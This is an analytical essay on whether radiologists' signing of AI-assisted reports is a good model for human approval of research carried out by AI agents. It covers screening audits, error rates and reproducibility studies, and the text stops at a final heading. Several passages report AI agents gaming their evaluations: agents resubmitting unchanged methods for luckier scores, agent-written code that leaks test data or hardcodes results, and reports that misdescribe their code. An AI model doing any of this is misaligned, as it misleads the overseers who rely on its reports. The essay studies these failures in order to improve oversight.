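# Radiologist sign-off as a model for human sign-off on automated AI research, and its limits

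## What a radiologist's signature does and why it is compared with review of AI research

A radiologist is a physician trained to diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The radiologist examines each image, writes a report and signs it. Software now reads some kinds of image as well as radiologists do, but in most settings a radiologist still signs the report. The signature is a form of sign-off, which is a named person's approval that releases work for use and makes that person answerable for it.

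AI systems have also begun to carry out research. In agent-run research, AI agents (language models that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision) choose or run the experiments, analyse the results and write the report. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the report and act on it. One idea is to have a qualified person, the signer, approve what the machine produced, as hospitals do with scans. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the signature accomplishes in radiology and whether it would accomplish the same things in a research group.

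### A mammogram, from image to signed report

A woman in her fifties goes for a routine screening mammogram, an X-ray exam meant to find breast cancer before it causes symptoms. A technologist takes the pictures, usually two of each breast. Detection software marks suspicious areas, often with a score for each. Other software can prepare the report. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a design in which the software picks a template for the exam, records measurements, supports comparison with earlier studies and suggests draft wording. In this design, the final report is still a signed document, and the interpreting clinician is responsible for it.

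The radiologist looks at the images with the software's marks available. In the head CT example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the radiologist may accept, ignore or override the software, decides what the report contains and can raise the alarm over an urgent finding. For the mammogram, the main choice is whether to call the woman back for more tests or let her wait for her next routine screening. The radiologist then signs the report and it goes out. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician performs the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

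Some screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge the same image independently and a set procedure settles disagreements. A review of the field, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), describes a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations in which software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. A person still read every image, but a second person read only the cases where the software and the first reader disagreed, which cut second human readings by up to 87%.

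### A study of reward hacking, from question to approval

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that grades a task without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes. Suppose an AI developer wants to change a model's training so that the model reward hacks less.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give this problem, along with nine other kinds of misbehaviour, to agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Four agents survey the literature, then five others work on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each starts from a briefing that defines the misbehaviour, names the benchmarks (standard tests) used to measure it and lists the rules. Before training anything, the agent chooses a method and writes a "mini-paper" covering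 the motivation, related work, training objective and data. The system freezes this document so the agent cannot rewrite its reasoning after seeing the score. One monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data, and another compares the code with the mini-paper. The agent then trains the target model, a small open model with about two billion parameters, for roughly half an hour. A separate evaluator scores it, and the result goes onto a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

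For each benchmark the score is the share of the available improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.70 has closed half the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall. A method must also pass a check for collateral damage on three tests of general ability. It fails if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lies wholly below the untrained model's. The method that Chen and colleagues report for reward hacking lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test by 10 points, or 20 problems out of 200. It still passed, because with samples of this size the check rejects only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

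Software grants every approval up to this point. People chose and inspected the benchmarks and put their names to the published paper, but no one signs off on an individual method. Adding that step would complete the parallel with the mammogram. A named researcher would receive the mini-paper, the scores and the research trace (the agents' logs, code, data and intermediate results). The researcher would have to approve the claim that this training change reduces reward hacking and leaves general ability largely intact before anyone trained another model with it.

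### Three jobs in one signature

In both cases the signature serves three purposes. It provides an occasion to catch errors, since the signer is supposed to examine the work before approving it. It settles who has to explain the work, correct it and take the consequences if it turns out wrong. It also controls release, because nothing leaves the system until somebody signs. In practice a signature can serve one of these purposes without serving the others, but people tend to talk about "human sign-off" as one safeguard that is either present or absent, because a single act is meant to serve all three.

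*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, for example, describes a breast-screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram. When both agreed not to recall the woman, software checked the images again and sent suspicious ones to an arbitrator. This extra step found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened. Without it, the women with those cancers would have received results that had gone through the proper channel, with two identifiable readers answerable for them, but the readers would have missed the cancers.

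In the reward-hacking study, the collateral-damage check controlled release as designed but let through a method with a 10-point loss in mathematics. Some of that loss may be noise, but a signer who saw only the word "pass" would not know to ask about it. Cheating can also be caught too late to control release. Chen and colleagues scanned the agents' records for cheating after each run and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. By the time it was caught, one of these resubmissions had reached the top three of a leaderboard that other agents consult when they choose what to build on.

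Errors can be caught even when nobody has signed the work or is answerable for it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe an experiment at Purdue University in which they set groups of agents to work on theoretical problems in optimisation and physical science and supplied no ideas of their own. Agents found and corrected every error the two researchers know of in the output, including the major ones, before a person looked at it. The researchers did not run an independent human review of the same material, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have caught those errors or others.

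People who study accountability worry about the opposite failure, in which someone signs without checking for errors. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls the result "unowned judgment", an evaluation or claim that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye's example is a peer reviewer who submits objections written by a model and could not defend them if the author replied. The reviewer is formally responsible, but nobody has judged the paper. Disclosure rules do not help much, because a reviewer who admits to using AI may have checked every sentence or none. Gusev and Bernal Neira make the same point about research approvals, remarking that "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review".

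### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

Three quantities describe how well a signer catches errors. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 machine outputs, which could be mammogram readings or finished research studies.

| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer objects | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Signer approves | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate of error is the share of machine outputs that are wrong before any human checks them, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the signer catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the signer lets through, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The same terms apply to a reader looking for disease, where the real problem is a cancer rather than a software error. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* defines sensitivity for medical tests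 as the percentage of people with a condition whom the test identifies, and specificity as the percentage of people without it whom the test clears.

After sign-off, 10 of the 865 approved outputs are still wrong, about 1.2%, so this signer has cut the error rate to roughly a quarter of what it was. The signer has also objected to 95 outputs that were correct. A signer who approved everything unread would make the right call 950 times in 1,000 and have perfect specificity, but would catch no errors. A high rate of correct approvals is therefore no evidence that anyone is reviewing. The share of objections that are justified also depends on the base rate. If only 5 outputs in 1,000 were wrong and the signer's skill stayed the same, about 4 of some 100 objections would be justified, compared with 40 of 135 in the table. Knowable Magazine makes the same point about medicine, noting that most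 diseases are uncommon, so any test for them is given to many healthy people and raises many false alarms.

Nobody can yet fill in such a table for the reward-hacking study. The 39 confirmed cheats are 2.4% of the methods, but that figure includes only cheats the monitor found, not honest mistakes.

### Why radiology is the usual example

Radiology features in these debates largely because of a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction in this remark (software will take over the reading of images) from the prescription (train no more radiologists). Hinton had the expertise to make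 the prediction, but the prescription also depended on what else radiologists do and on how hospitals, insurers and regulators behave. In 2025 Hinton qualified the forecast, saying that it had concerned only image analysis.

Demand for radiologists has grown since. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, by Mousa's count. The number of active radiologists in the United States has risen by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, who also cites 7,469 open job postings as of May 2026 and average pay of $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, grew by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The shortage extends to the technologists who take the images. The San Francisco Bay Area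 has about 600 fewer of them than expected for a labour market of its size, Jones (2026) wrote with Patrick O'Donnell in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. They also warn that AI may be absorbing the routine work on which beginners used to learn. That could affect the supply of future signers too.

Mousa offers three explanations for the gap between forecast and outcome.

- Software that beats doctors on benchmarks does worse in hospitals. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital that did not supply the training data, and of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had faced data from a single hospital.
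- Law and insurance favour a human reader. The US Food and Drug Administration asks much more of software that works without a physician than of software that assists one, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover the former.
- Reading images is only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that interpretation took 36% of their time. The rest went on supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar work.

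Mousa adds that when scans became quicker to read, doctors ordered more of them. Mousa suggests that many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble radiology because they involve varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand, so software at first creates more human work. Mousa offers this as a guide to the first years of a technology and acknowledges that a sharp rise in AI capability could change the pattern.

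Gans draws a similar lesson by comparing radiologists to the miner's canary. A canary may die of something other than gas, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe, and radiologists are still doing well. But radiologists have protections that could keep them employed even if AI could do their work. A LessWrong essay titled *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out that customers may not legally hire anyone else, that a competitor who tried to do without radiologists would still have to pay them, and that lawsuits would probably follow. The essay sampled ten AI radiology products and found none that a patient could legally use directly. Only one had a billing code, which could be billed only together with human work. Research has few such protections. No law requires a licensed person to approve a machine learning experiment before others rely on it.

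The inference has a second gap, whichever side is right about jobs. Staffing and pay show that health systems still want radiologists, but they are weak evidence of how many software errors radiologists catch. A research group would need that figure before copying the arrangement.

### The case for the comparison

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of radiology sign-off with review of agent-run research. The closest work is *Research with AI Agents* (2026), which argues that humans must remain responsible for AI-assisted research and uses a neighbouring specialty, pathology (the diagnosis of disease from tissue), as an example. It notes that in pathology the EU's AI Act already requires human oversight, and a pathologist must validate AI outputs before clinical use. Anyone defending the radiology comparison has to build the rest of the argument from separate work on radiology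 and on agent-run research.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that good software leaves radiologists evaluating decisions that are mostly correct and looking for the rare wrong one. A researcher approving the output of capable agents would be in much the same position. Langlotz also explains why a less accurate human can still add something. If software detects 95% of the nodules in lung scans and radiologists detect 90%, the software misses 50 of every 1,000 nodules. If a radiologist's misses are statistically independent of the software's, the radiologist will find 45 of those 50, leaving only 5 undetected. If the radiologist misses the same 50, the second look adds nothing.

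*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that human and AI errors overlap only partly. People make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, while software makes them when data is unfamiliar or context is missing. Combining the two can therefore improve accuracy. In a study of prostate MRI with 61 readers from 17 countries, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. These gains are modest. The study also compared radiologists with and without software, so it does not show how much radiologists add to software, which is what matters for research sign-off.

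*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking AI-produced results, observes that a passing check certifies only the thing checked, not the author's claim about it, and that no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. In the reward-hacking study, the evaluator can establish that a model's scores improved on certain benchmarks, but whether that amounts to "less reward hacking" depends on what the words mean and what the benchmarks leave out. The proposal therefore keeps human verification at four decision points. A radiologist makes a comparable judgment when deciding what a suspicious patch means for a particular patient.

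The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* reports a warning that heavy reliance on agents may create a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible when errors or fabricated information cause harm. A signature formally fills this gap by naming someone. Ye would go further and have institutions identify the most important judgements and require someone who can explain each one, endorse it and take charge of correcting it.

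Gusev and Bernal Neira make a case for human reviewers, though they are sceptical of it. They think that nothing a reviewer contributes depends on being human, but that human reviewers currently have two advantages over agents. The first is independence from the author, which makes their errors less correlated with the author's, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes and to rate their own output too highly. The second is accountability, because a reviewer who passes flawed work loses reputation.

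They reply that both can be supplied in other ways. For independence, a research group can have another developer's model do the review, with instructions to look for faults and no shared context. They concede that this reduces the correlation without removing it. If each reviewer misses a given error with probability 0.2, like the signer in the table, nine fully independent reviewers would all miss it about once in two million times. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes, and two such votes would both miss the error once in 25 times. A human reader whose mistakes really are different could be worth more than several extra models, if that person has the time and skill to read the work. Finding the time is a serious problem, since their agents produced in weeks what would take months to review.

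On accountability, Gusev and Bernal Neira answer that an agent has no reputation to lose but does have a measurable record, which is a firmer basis for trust than a reputation that hardly anyone checks. This is persuasive about trust, since a research group can use an error rate to judge how much to rely on the next result from the same agents. But an error rate does not determine who must withdraw a wrong result, warn those who built on it or make up for the damage. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that, whoever does the reviewing, some person or institution must still answer for the decision that follows, much as journal editors do today.

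## How an error becomes known after signing

A signer can learn from a mistake only if somebody later discovers it. Discovering it requires ground truth, meaning a later or independent fact that shows whether a reading or research claim was right. Radiologists get ground truth from several sources, and US law requires breast-screening clinics to collect some of it and report it to the radiologist who signed. Researchers can also get ground truth, sometimes faster than any hospital could, but its quality depends heavily on the kind of claim.

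### How doctors find out whether a reading was right

Tissue gives the most direct evidence of whether a radiologist's reading was right. If a mammogram looks suspicious and further images do not resolve the doubt, a doctor takes a biopsy, a small sample that a pathologist examines under a microscope. Similarly, when a surgeon removes an appendix because a CT scan suggested appendicitis, a pathologist can see whether it was inflamed. In other cases doctors prefer to wait and take another image. A small spot in the lung that has not changed in two years is probably harmless, but one that has doubled in size needs attention.

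Even a biopsy is not always final. Pathologists can disagree about borderline tissue, and the needle can miss the abnormal area. Many findings never reach a pathologist. The patient may change hospitals, decline further tests or die of something else. Doctors also usually treat a spot that stays the same size as harmless without establishing what it was.

Most of these checks also follow a positive reading. Doctors don't biopsy a healthy-looking breast to check the radiologist's reading, so a missed cancer comes to light when the woman notices a lump or at a later screening. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening exam and before the next one is due. Interval cancers are the main evidence about what screening misses, and there are many of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9% to 71.7% for the German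 screening programme between 2011 and 2016, even with double reading.

An interval cancer does not prove that the reader made a mistake, because some tumours become visible only after the exam. Radiologists check by re-examining the earlier mammogram. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) describes how two experienced breast radiologists sorted the earlier images of 429 Swedish women into true negatives, cases with minimal signs and false negatives. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar review in Switzerland, where radiologists found nothing abnormal in 82 of 119 mammograms, even in hindsight, and classed the other 37 as potentially missed. Counting all 119 as reading errors would have given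 about three times as many errors as the review supports. Even 37 may be too high, because a faint shadow is easier to notice once you know that a cancer developed.

### How the US audit reports back to the reader

American mammography clinics have to run what the regulations call a medical outcomes audit. The rules, in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, require each clinic to follow up every positive mammogram and compare the pathology results with the radiologist's report. At least once a year the clinic must work out three figures for each radiologist and for all of them together:

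- **Positive predictive value:** the percentage of patients with positive mammograms who turn out to have breast cancer within a year.
- **Cancer detection rate:** the number of cancers, per 1,000 women screened, that doctors diagnose within a year among the women the radiologist flagged.
- **Recall rate:** the percentage of screening mammograms after which the radiologist asks for more images.

One radiologist at the clinic analyses the results, gives each colleague their own figures and the clinic's, and documents any follow-up. A new clinic has a year to begin its first audit and another year to finish it, which leaves time for patients to complete their tests. The FDA's guidance on the 2023 revision of the rules lists the same three figures.

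Recall rate, positive predictive value and detection rate do not measure sensitivity, the share of cancers that a radiologist catches. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 screening mammograms and recalls 100 women, 5 of whom have cancer. The recall rate is 10%, the positive predictive value is 5% and the detection rate is 5 per 1,000, whether the radiologist missed no cancers among the other 900 women or missed three. A low detection rate can be a sign of missed cancers, but it can also mean that few of the women had cancer.

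The rules also cover missed cancers, though less firmly. If cancers in former patients "become known to the facility", it must promptly follow up the surgical or pathology results and review the mammograms taken before the diagnosis. A woman whose cancer is diagnosed at a hospital in another city may never enter the audit. I-O-Trak's *About These Reports*, a help page for audit software, describes true negatives as "estimated" and open to correction if contrary evidence arrives.

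The invented table of 1,000 machine outputs in the previous section would have the same gap if someone followed up only the signer's 135 objections. They would learn that 40 were justified but not that the signer had approved 10 wrong outputs, so they could not calculate the signer's sensitivity.

### The MASAI trial and its interval cancers

A large trial can improve on a clinic's audit by tracing the cancers that appear after negative exams. The main example for AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software estimated each exam's risk, sent high-risk exams to two radiologists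 and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, including any that appeared within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

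The sensitivity figures look like the better news, but they need some care. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, brings together the trial's separate publications. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, for 44% less reading work. Sensitivity follows from these rates:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

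Sensitivity in the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. In the standard group it is 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The denominator includes only cancers that were found, which came to 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the standard group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the difference. If chance does not explain all of it, some women in the standard group had cancers that nobody had found two years later. Later screening will find some of those. Others might never cause harm, and finding them would be overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so its results do not show how many of the extra findings helped the women.

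The answer also took a long time. Gommers and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined the trial and more than three years after the last.

### Several kinds of claim under one signature

Research has no single equivalent of the biopsy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks the available checks by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is to pass without being right. Formal proof is the highest of the eight levels, followed by executable tests and then by physical instruments and simulators. Expert human judgement is sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. The survey places most research by language-model agents in the lower levels, unless the task comes with a stronger check.

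One report can contain claims from several levels. In the reward-hacking study from the previous section, a rise in benchmark scores is a measurement, and "less reward hacking" is an interpretation of it. A claim that the method will work on next year's model would be a forecast. A single signature on the mini-paper would cover all of these, even though it would take very different evidence to prove each one wrong.

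### Proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. If the proof passes and assumes nothing unproved, nobody needs to read it to know that it is valid, so such proofs are candidates for release without a human reading them. But a Lean statement can be good mathematics and still mistranslate the claim in the paper, and Ding and colleagues explain that the checker cannot detect this.

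Gusev and Bernal Neira cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours. The proof covers versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, but most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without such a force. Someone who signed off on the headline because Lean had accepted the proof would be approving a claim that Lean never checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge the same gap in their own project. When they published their agents' machine-checked proofs, they had not yet compared the formal statements with the claims in the agents' drafts.

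The checking program can be faulty too, particularly if it is newer and less widely used than Lean. In one of Gusev and Bernal Neira's projects, agents built software that produced bounds for optimisation problems, with certificates that a separate program could check. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the original bounds still passed, and a new campaign raised the number to 203. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false, but 81 of them had lost the justification that a signer would have relied on.

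An audit that corrects its own certificates within weeks gives very fast feedback compared with ordinary publication, where an error in a proof can go unnoticed for years. Researchers widely used the generalised quantum Stein's lemma after its publication in 2010, but nobody found the gap in its proof for 13 years. A new proof has since passed the proof checker Lean.

### Measured results and the ReAgent audit

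Someone else can check a reported experimental result by rerunning the experiment. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Text* for the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that has released 188 repositories. Each repository is supposed to contain an agent-written report, the code behind it and the experimental results.

Shen and colleagues had to set aside 92 of the 188 before they could begin, treating them as unverifiable rather than wrong. Three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a checkpoint, the file that stores a trained model.

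The researchers tested the other 96 in two ways. First, they checked whether the code does what the report describes. Three Claude models searched for possible mismatches, and three of the researchers verified what the models found and inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing. Second, they checked whether the numbers could be reproduced. Agents reran the experiments in isolated environments, and the researchers went through the logs and repeated some failed runs by hand.

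| | Code matches report | Code does not match report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

Only 25 repositories passed both tests, about a quarter of those that anyone could audit.

A failure to reproduce does not always mean that the claim was false. In one of the 63 failures, the reported image-quality score was 32.24, but the rerun reached only 30.66 because the file that should have contained a trained model was a saved web page. Shen and colleagues recorded this case as blocked. A signer who saw only "not reproduced" would have misjudged the research, though refusing to sign might still have been right.

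The mismatches between code and report, which affected 28 of the 96 repositories, were more serious. In ten cases a method existed and ran but differed substantially from its description. Seven cases were leaks, in which the test data or its answers influenced training or tuning. In four cases the code did not use settings as described, and in another four a described method was missing from the code. One repository had its results typed into the program. Shen and colleagues found no invented datasets.

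The eight repositories whose numbers reproduced despite a mismatch matter most for sign-off. A reviewer who reran them would have seen the reported figures and probably approved the work, even though the figures did not support the claims in the report. If test answers leak into training, for instance, every rerun produces the same inflated score, but the inflation disappears when the model is tested on new data. If the code runs a different method from the one in the report, the score may be real, but anyone who builds on the described method may not get it. One repository credited propensity-feature augmentation with improving estimates of treatment effects, but its code used a different technique.

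The table also shows that a successful rerun is weak evidence that the description is accurate. Of the repositories whose numbers reproduced, 24% had a mismatch, compared with 32% of the others, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. A biopsy is a stronger check because it examines the tissue itself and doesn't rely on the image that raised the suspicion. A rerun uses the same code that produced the claim, so it repeats any errors in that code.

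Comparing code with a report takes skilled labour, which Shen and colleagues try to automate with a system called ReAgent. It performs both tests, and they measured it against their own verdicts. Using GPT-5.4, by now an old model, ReAgent identified 23 of the 28 mismatched repositories, including seven of the eight whose numbers reproduced, but it wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Its verdicts on both tests agreed with the researchers' for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for a general-purpose coding agent on the same model. All the repositories came from one research system, so error rates elsewhere could be quite different. Shen and colleagues also warn that a repository can pass both tests and still contain a badly designed experiment.

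### Interpretations

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) shows what problems can remain when a study's numbers are not in doubt. It reports five consecutive runs in which an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose its own research question, carried out the study and wrote it up. A reviewer agent based on a different developer's model, Claude Opus 5.5, then received each draft with its research trace, reran all five studies and reproduced every reported number. One regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original.

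The reviewer still asked for major revisions to four drafts and minor revisions to the fifth. It raised 40 points in all, and the main ones were about what the results meant:

- One draft reported that correcting a satellite-based measure did not consistently improve the detection of changes in tree cover. The measure had contained little to correct, so the result was largely predictable.
- A study of temperature forecasts presented findings that mostly followed from the mathematics of the 50 forecasts it used.
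- A study of crop diversity used the same database of farmers' declarations both as the truth and as the source of the labels that were supposed to audit it.
- A paper on mapping small wetlands opened with the largest of its four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.
- The last draft credited satellite data with improving the matching of similar wetlands, although scrambled versions of the data had changed the results just as much.

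Only the fifth complaint got the reviewer's most serious rating, and it is also the easiest to settle. Before seeing any results, the agent wrote down a rule for when it could claim an improvement, but it did not follow that rule in its abstract. The reviewer could establish this from dated records. The agent withdrew the claim and wrote that an effect of the satellite data "was not established". The planned conditions that the wetland-mapping paper left out can be checked in much the same way, because the plan was on file. The frozen mini-papers in Chen and colleagues' reward-hacking study give a signer a similar record to check against.

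No such record exists for the other complaints. How much weight to give a predictable result is a matter of judgement, and no later event will show that the judgement was wrong. The agent accepted 29 of the 40 points fully and 11 in part, but agreement between two models is not ground truth. Fujimura had not yet arranged a human evaluation of the papers, and nobody reviewed the final versions. Fujimura also stresses that rerunning an agent's own code does not validate its reference labels or interpretations.

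Outside experts sometimes reopen an interpretation after publication. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how the laboratory had identified what it made, and therefore whether it had succeeded. This kind of correction depends on the claim being interesting enough to attract critics, which is unlikely for a minor finding within a developer's research programme.

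### Claims about models that do not exist yet

AI developers often care most about claims that nobody can test before sign-off. Chen and colleagues' agents tested their training methods on a small model. A developer who wanted to use one of those methods in a much larger successor would have to approve it before the successor existed. Ding and colleagues describe the same difficulty with agents that predict the results of clinical trials nobody has run. A reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the reasoning is coherent, but the prediction could still be wrong.

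A clear mammogram is also a forecast that the woman probably won't develop symptoms of breast cancer before her next exam. She or her doctors find out within the next year or two whether it was right, because a lump gives her a reason to see a doctor, doctors can recognise cancer, and the screening programme has a record of whom it screened. A training method that fails in a larger model may not produce noticeable symptoms, so researchers would have to decide beforehand what failure would look like and then test the larger model for it.

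Even after a clear failure, the developer would have to work out whether the method had failed or something else had changed, because the larger model would differ from the small one in its data, training and uses. Radiologists face a milder version of this problem when they re-read old mammograms to separate missed cancers from new ones, because they have the original image.

### Delay, cost and what a signer can learn

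| Claim | What can settle it | When | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious mammogram | Biopsy, surgery, further images | Usually within a year | Nature of borderline tissue |
| Clear mammogram | Whether a cancer appears | Two years or more | Cancers that surface elsewhere or never |
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Before signing | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Measured result | Rerun, plus comparison of code and report | Before signing, if the files exist | Whether the experiment was a good test |
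| Interpretation | A rule written in advance, or new experiments | Sometimes never | Often the claim itself |
| Forecast about a future model | Tests on that model | After the decision | Why a method failed |

Errors can be found faster in research than in radiology when a computer can do the checking. Fujimura's reviewer needed between 20 and 73 minutes per paper, whereas the MASAI result took years. The studies in those papers were small, with each experiment limited to 30 minutes on a laptop. Repeating a large training run can cost as much as the original. Human review takes a long time even when the experiments need little computing. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days for each of the 53 papers and experimental programmes their agents produced, or about 160 working days in total, and they think this is probably too low.

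In radiology, patient care already covers much of the cost of checking a radiologist's accuracy. A doctor orders a biopsy because the patient may need treatment, and the result also gives information about the radiologist's accuracy. The clinic has to collect and match the records, but it does not pay for biopsies just to grade its staff. Almost nobody would rerun an experiment except to check it, so a research group has to budget for finding out whether its results were right.

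Research can get much more complete feedback than mammography. Doctors cannot biopsy women with clear mammograms, but a research group can recheck as many approved studies as its resources allow without hurting anyone. That would reveal the kind of error that the American mammography audit mostly leaves out. To do this, the group has to keep the files needed to rerun each study. Among 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that a rerun needs. A developer reviewing its own agents' work can solve this problem by refusing to sign any study submitted without these files.

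Radiologists read thousands of similar images, so a rate from last year's exams gives some indication of next year's, but they learn slowly about what they miss. At the rates in MASAI's standard group, 2,000 exams would produce about ten cancers found at screening and three or four interval cancers. A radiologist with two interval cancers one year and six the next may not have become any worse. The rarity of errors also affects how carefully people look, which makes scarce feedback a bigger problem than these numbers alone suggest. A research signer could receive a detailed correction within the hour, but the study it concerns may have little in common with the next one, and the developer may replace the agents that produced it within months.

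Only some research claims therefore suit radiology's sequence, in which a person signs, the outcome arrives later and somebody reports it back. The sequence is a poor model for proofs and for measured results that are easy to repeat, because the signer can get the answer before signing and should insist on it. It fits fairly well for expensive experiments that a group can repeat only occasionally. It also fits forecasts about future models, provided that someone names the test and the date in advance and the group can reverse its decision if the forecast fails. It does not fit most interpretations, though a group can make some of them fit by having agents commit to a rule before they see their results, as in the wetland study.

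Under the mammography rules, when a former patient is found to have cancer, the clinic must review the patient's earlier images. A research group could copy this duty with little effort by reopening the original approval whenever a signed result fails in later use and telling the signer what went wrong.

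## How often the machine is wrong and what that does to the reviewer

How much a signature adds depends on how many errors there are to find. The base rate of error, meaning how often the software is wrong, is easy to confuse with how common disease is among the people screened. A radiologist reading alone looks for disease, but one checking a machine's output looks for the machine's mistakes, which can be much rarer than disease.

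### Rare cancers and rarer misses

Suppose that 10,000 women have a screening mammogram, that 5 in every 1,000 have breast cancer, and that the software's sensitivity is 90%. These inputs are illustrative, though *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a similar cancer rate of three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. The software would flag 45 of the 50 women with cancer and miss 5. The radiologist would see a cancer once in every 200 exams, but a cancer that the software missed only once in every 2,000.

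False alarms are software errors too, and there are many more of them. If the software also flags 10% of the women without cancer (another illustrative figure), the results look like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the exam | 45 | 995 | 1,040 | 96% |
| Software clears the exam | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 | 0.06% |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 10% |

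The software is wrong on 10% of exams overall, but it is wrong on nearly all the exams it flags and almost none of those it clears. The radiologist therefore gets constant practice at dismissing false alarms. Finding missed cancers is much harder, because only about one in 1,800 cleared exams contains one. A radiologist who read 2,000 exams a year would come across about one such miss a year, and might not notice it.

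### A hundred agent-written reports

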